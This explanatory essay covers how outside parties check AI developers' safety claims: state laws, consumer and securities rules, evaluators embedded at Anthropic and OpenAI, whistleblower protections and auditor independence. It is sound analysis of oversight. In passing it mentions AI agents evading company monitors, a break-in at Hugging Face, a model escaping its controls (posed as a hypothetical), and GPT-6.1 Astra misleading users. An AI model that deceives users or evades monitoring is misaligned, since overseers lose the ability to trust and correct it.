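New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

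Consumer law covers many claims that these two laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

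The same reasoning would apply to a promise that an agent never sends money without permission. It would be much harder to apply to a Dot in a bow tie or the phrase "much better aligned", because courts tend to dismiss vague praise as puffery that no reasonable customer relies on. Consumer law can also be slow. California's DMV filed its case over Tesla's marketing in 2022, and Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" there in 2026.

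A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business in its offering documents. Investors who lose money can sue over an important misstatement or omission in those documents without proving that the company meant to deceive. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to disclose risks that its advertising leaves out. When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq, it repeated the warning that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, whereas in its television commercial it only asked whether AI could be trusted.

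Risk warnings to investors are weaker evidence than they look, because companies get into trouble for omitting a risk but rarely for listing too many. A careful company and a reckless one would both warn that AI could cause serious harm. Specific admissions are more useful. If a prospectus included how often a company's agents evade its monitors, customers could compare that figure with the claims in its commercials.

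### Examiners inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of several organisations that now place staff inside AI companies.

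METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the deepest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and about the same access to internal tools as the company's risk assessors.

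Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and it decides what falls into those categories. But METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new AI, which matters because safety research may not keep up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, and METR held about fifteen interviews. The first results came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024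 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but readers could easily have assumed that the speedup was well below two, and only someone who had seen the private version could correct them.

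METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so they can see how much they are taking on trust.

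METR has questioned Anthropic's risk assessments even when it agreed that the risk was low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to reveal much, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though its argument didn't establish it. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

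### Narrower access at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lets Transluce's staff spend six weeks, from early December, studying selected safety tests and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

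The agreement lets Transluce report results about internal-only models to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not publish them. This is a serious gap because unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor has missed something, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

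NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

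Customers can learn a lot if an auditor has the right to disclose a refusal. In the earlier example, an auditor failed 170 of 1,000 systems, and 80 of those were dangerous. Suppose companies can suppress a failed audit, and another 1,000 systems, with the same 10% share of dangerous ones, are never audited. If nobody knows which systems the auditor examined, a customer who sees no result is looking at one of 1,170 systems, of which 180 are dangerous.

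180 ÷ 1,170 ≈ 15%

If the auditor is allowed to announce that it finished an audit and that the company blocked the result, a customer who hears this knows the system is one of the 170 failures. The chance that the system is dangerous is then 47%, even though the auditor has revealed none of its findings.

### Employees who contradict the company

Employees sometimes know about things that no examiner has thought to ask about. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law, the developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous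 internal channel for reporting these concerns.

The law's protections would have done little for the best-known insiders so far. Tom Cunningham's complaint at OpenAI was about research on jobs, which falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Jacob Coxon posted on X and other insiders spoke to Axios, but the law protects only people who tell the authorities or the right people at work. An engineer who knew that a model had escaped its controls while the company denied it would be much better protected if they reported it that way, though the public might hear nothing until the state acted.

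Contracts can also deter former employees from disputing a company's reassurances. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox.

Share offerings give employees another way to report misleading safety claims. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who can prove that a company misled its investors about safety may have legal protection and a financial reason to come forward. The reward also gives some people a reason to exaggerate, so their documents are better evidence than their apparent sincerity.

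### Silence, dependence and the auditor's logo

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This worry is reasonable for voluntary speech, since a cautious lawyer might have advised Pachocki not to publish an essay on the weaknesses of OpenAI's monitoring. But a large developer can't avoid the subject entirely, because SB 53 requires it to summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model.

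Vague claims are harder to prevent than false ones. A company that fears a fine for false claims may make more statements like "We take safety seriously," which are almost impossible to disprove. Lawmakers can address this by requiring specific disclosures, such as the number of serious incidents each quarter, as well as punishing false ones. Researchers could test whether the law has made companies vaguer by counting the checkable claims in their safety documents from before and after it took effect in January 2026.

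Assessors may also go easy on a company that controls their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff.

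METR's record partly answers the concern about auditors' dependence on companies, since it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and still got deeper access in the autumn. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing. But nobody knows how METR would behave if a finding threatened a major release. If dependence led the auditor in the example to pass half of the dangerous systems instead of a fifth, a system that passed would have a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, up from 2.4% but still below the 8.6% chance based on the company's word alone.

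Financial ties make the problem worse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. Accenture may well report honestly, but readers should give a favourable report from it less weight than one from an assessor with no financial stake in Anthropic.

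Companies can also use an audit as advertising. Customers can't tell from the phrase "independently assessed" whether the assessors searched for deception across a whole training run or reviewed a few tests for six weeks. Goodfire's work, for example, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements. That may well make the models safer, but it gives customers little to check.

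### The power to stop a system

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for authorities that can order a bank to change its practices or close it, while METR can only publish what it finds.

| Arrangement | What the checker can see | What the public gets | If the company has misled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | What developers must file | Developers' own reports, and anonymised incident data from 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
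| METR at Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR's findings, with redactions | METR can publish its criticism |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Findings about released models | Transluce can publish some findings and take the rest to a board committee |
| Employees under SB 53 | Whatever they see at work | Nothing until the authorities act | The attorney general can investigate |
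| California's DMV and driverless taxis | What companies file and what it demands | Decisions on permits | It can take the cars off the road |

In 2023, California's DMV used its power to suspend Cruise's permits because the company had left out key facts about a crash. The suspension did Cruise far more damage than its later fine. In the experiment with news about a nuclear plant, news of a citizens' board with the power to shut the plant also raised trust more than any other good news.

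A company has more reason to hide problems from someone who can close it down. TEPCO kept quiet about tsunami risks partly because it feared that its reactors would have to stay idle, and Cruise left details out of what it told the regulator that issued its permits. A wrongful shutdown can also hurt people, as the winter deaths after Japan closed its reactors suggest.

The power to stop a system works best when the company cannot withdraw the examiners' access and does not pay them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but it is part of the board of the foundation that controls the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It would be worth checking whether the proposal gives anyone outside the company the power to halt a model and, if so, who could overrule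 them.

### A checklist for calming statements

1. Could the statement turn out to be false? Nobody can disprove a mascot, and OpenAI's word "mitigated" could mean either "reduced" or "solved".
2. Would the company have said the same if the system were dangerous? If it usually would, its assurance barely changes the odds. For a warning, ask whether the company would have given it about a safe system.
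3. Is it about the harm you are worried about? Google measured the water for one prompt, while people near data centres were asking about their reservoirs.
4. What did the company leave out? GPT-6 Astra drew half as many flags for misbehaviour as its predecessor, but it was also harder to monitor.
5. Who checked it, and could they have published a bad result? METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, while Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models.
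6. What did the company give up by making the statement? OpenAI lost a planned product when it admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra misled users.
7. Will anyone drop a precaution because of it? Some Tesla drivers who trusted the name "Autopilot" stopped watching the road.
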